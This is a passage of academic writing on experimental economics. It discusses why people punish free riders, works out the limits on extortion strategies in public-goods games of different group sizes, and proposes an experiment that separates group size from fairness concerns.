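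Punishing a free rider can help the other members even if the punisher isn't trying to help them. She may be angry or want to reduce the free rider's lead over her. In a group that stays together, she may also expect to gain from higher contributions later. Fehr and Gächter report punishment that brought the punisher no material benefit, which is evidence against the last motive but not the other two.

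Charness and Rabin point out that a person who lowers the payoff of someone ahead of her may dislike inequality, or may like to do better than others. A purely competitive player would also be happy to hurt people who are behind her. In the public-goods game, contributors did most of the punishing and mostly punished free riders, so a general taste for beating others is not the most likely explanation. Retaliation or a dislike of being behind could each explain this pattern.

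People do not always punish when they can. In one of the two-player games run by Charness and Rabin, a participant could accept 200 while the other player got 800, or leave both with nothing. All 36 participants accepted the 200 when the other player had made no decision. When the other player had first turned down an even split, 6 of 58 left both with nothing. So the large effect of punishment in public-goods games may come from a minority of punishers whom the others have good reason to fear.

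### How unfair an extortioner can be in a group

The method behind the two-player extortion programs also works in groups. A player can make her gain a fixed multiple of the others' average gain, but the multiple she can enforce shrinks as the group grows.

Suppose each player either contributes one unit or nothing, with an MPCR of 0.4. The most one-sided outcome for the extortioner is that she never contributes while everyone else always does. She then receives 0.4(n − 1) per round. Each of the others receives the same amount but has paid one unit for it, so each gains 0.4(n − 1) − 1. No strategy of this kind can enforce a ratio larger than the ratio between these two gains:

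| Players | Extortioner's gain | Gain of each of the others | Largest extortion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | No limit |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 39.6 | 38.6 | 1.03 |

In a group of three, two players lose money if they contribute without the third, so they depend on her for any gain and she can demand as large a share of it as she likes. In a group of ten, the other nine can benefit a good deal from each other's contributions, so she has little to threaten them with. She can't achieve the strong program's factor of 3 there, and even the mild program's factor of 1.5 is slightly too high.

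A single extortioner in a large group can impose only a small proportional unfairness on the others, and in Fehr and Schmidt's formula each member gives that one person little weight. Fair-minded members would therefore have less to object to, even if they cared just as much about fairness. However, the limit on extortion depends on the payoffs, and members who extort together would have more power than one who acts alone.

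The other members may also free-ride on each other. In a pair, the partner receives the whole benefit of winning the extortioner's cooperation. In a group, each member can leave it to the rest to keep the extortioner contributing, so full cooperation may be the best policy for all of them together without being the most profitable choice for any one of them.

### Why the evidence from pairs and groups is hard to compare

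The contrast between fair-minded pairs and selfish groups comes from experiments that differ in much more than the number of players:

| | Extortion experiments in pairs | Standard public-goods experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Other players | One program that never changes its strategy | Several people who change their behaviour |
| Choices | Cooperate or defect | Usually any amount from nothing to everything |
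| Length | 60 or 500 rounds | Often 10 to 25 rounds |
| Most profitable choice for a player who cannot influence the others | Does not arise, because the program responds to her | Contribute nothing |
| Effect of withholding cooperation on her own earnings | Lowers them over the whole game | Raises them in that round |

Any of these differences could change how much fairness we observe. The last one matters most, because a refusal is evidence of fairness only if it costs the person money.

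Even the range of choices has a large effect. In half of their sessions, Martínez-Martínez and Normann let people choose any level of cooperation between none and full, as players can in most public-goods games. Cooperation was much lower than when people had to choose either none or full, even in pairs, although the intermediate levels might have helped them build trust in small steps. An experimenter who compared a two-player game with two choices and a four-player game with many could easily mistake the effect of the choices for an effect of group size.

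Learning does not easily explain the contrast either. By the influence measure that Burton-Chellew and West use for public-goods games, a player in a pair with an MPCR of 0.7 controls 30% of the possible variation in her payoff, and a player in a group of four controls 12.5%. People who learn from their own payoffs should therefore learn fastest in pairs, so if selfish learning accounts for behaviour in groups, we would expect it to be at least as strong in a two-player version of the same game. The extortion experiments use a different game, in which the reward for cooperating comes later.

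The comparison of 237 public-goods games doesn't settle whether people care less about fairness in larger groups. If they do, contributions might fall faster in those groups, but contributions fell more slowly. Slower learning would produce this pattern whether or not concern for fairness also weakened.

A closer comparison would keep the two-player game and change only the number of partners. A participant could play against one, three or eight copies of the strong extortionate program at once, making one choice per round that applied to all of them. Each copy would respond only to its own game with her. She would earn her average payoff across the copies, so cooperation would pay equally well however many there were. The inequality between her and each copy would also stay the same.

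The experimenters would run the same versions with the generous program. If participants accepted extortion more readily from eight partners than from one, but cooperated with generous partners equally in both cases, fairness would seem to count for less in the larger group. Averaging over eight copies would also make it easier to see that cooperating raises earnings, so participants in every group size should get a table of average earnings before they start.

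To test whether people hold back from punishing because it would hurt the innocent, the experimenters could replace seven of the eight extortionate copies with generous ones. A participant who defected to punish the extortioner would then also punish the seven generous copies. In a second version, she could choose separately for each partner. If she defected only against the extortioner in the second version and cooperated with everyone in the first, that would show she still cared about fairness in the group but couldn't act on it in the first version without hurting the generous partners.
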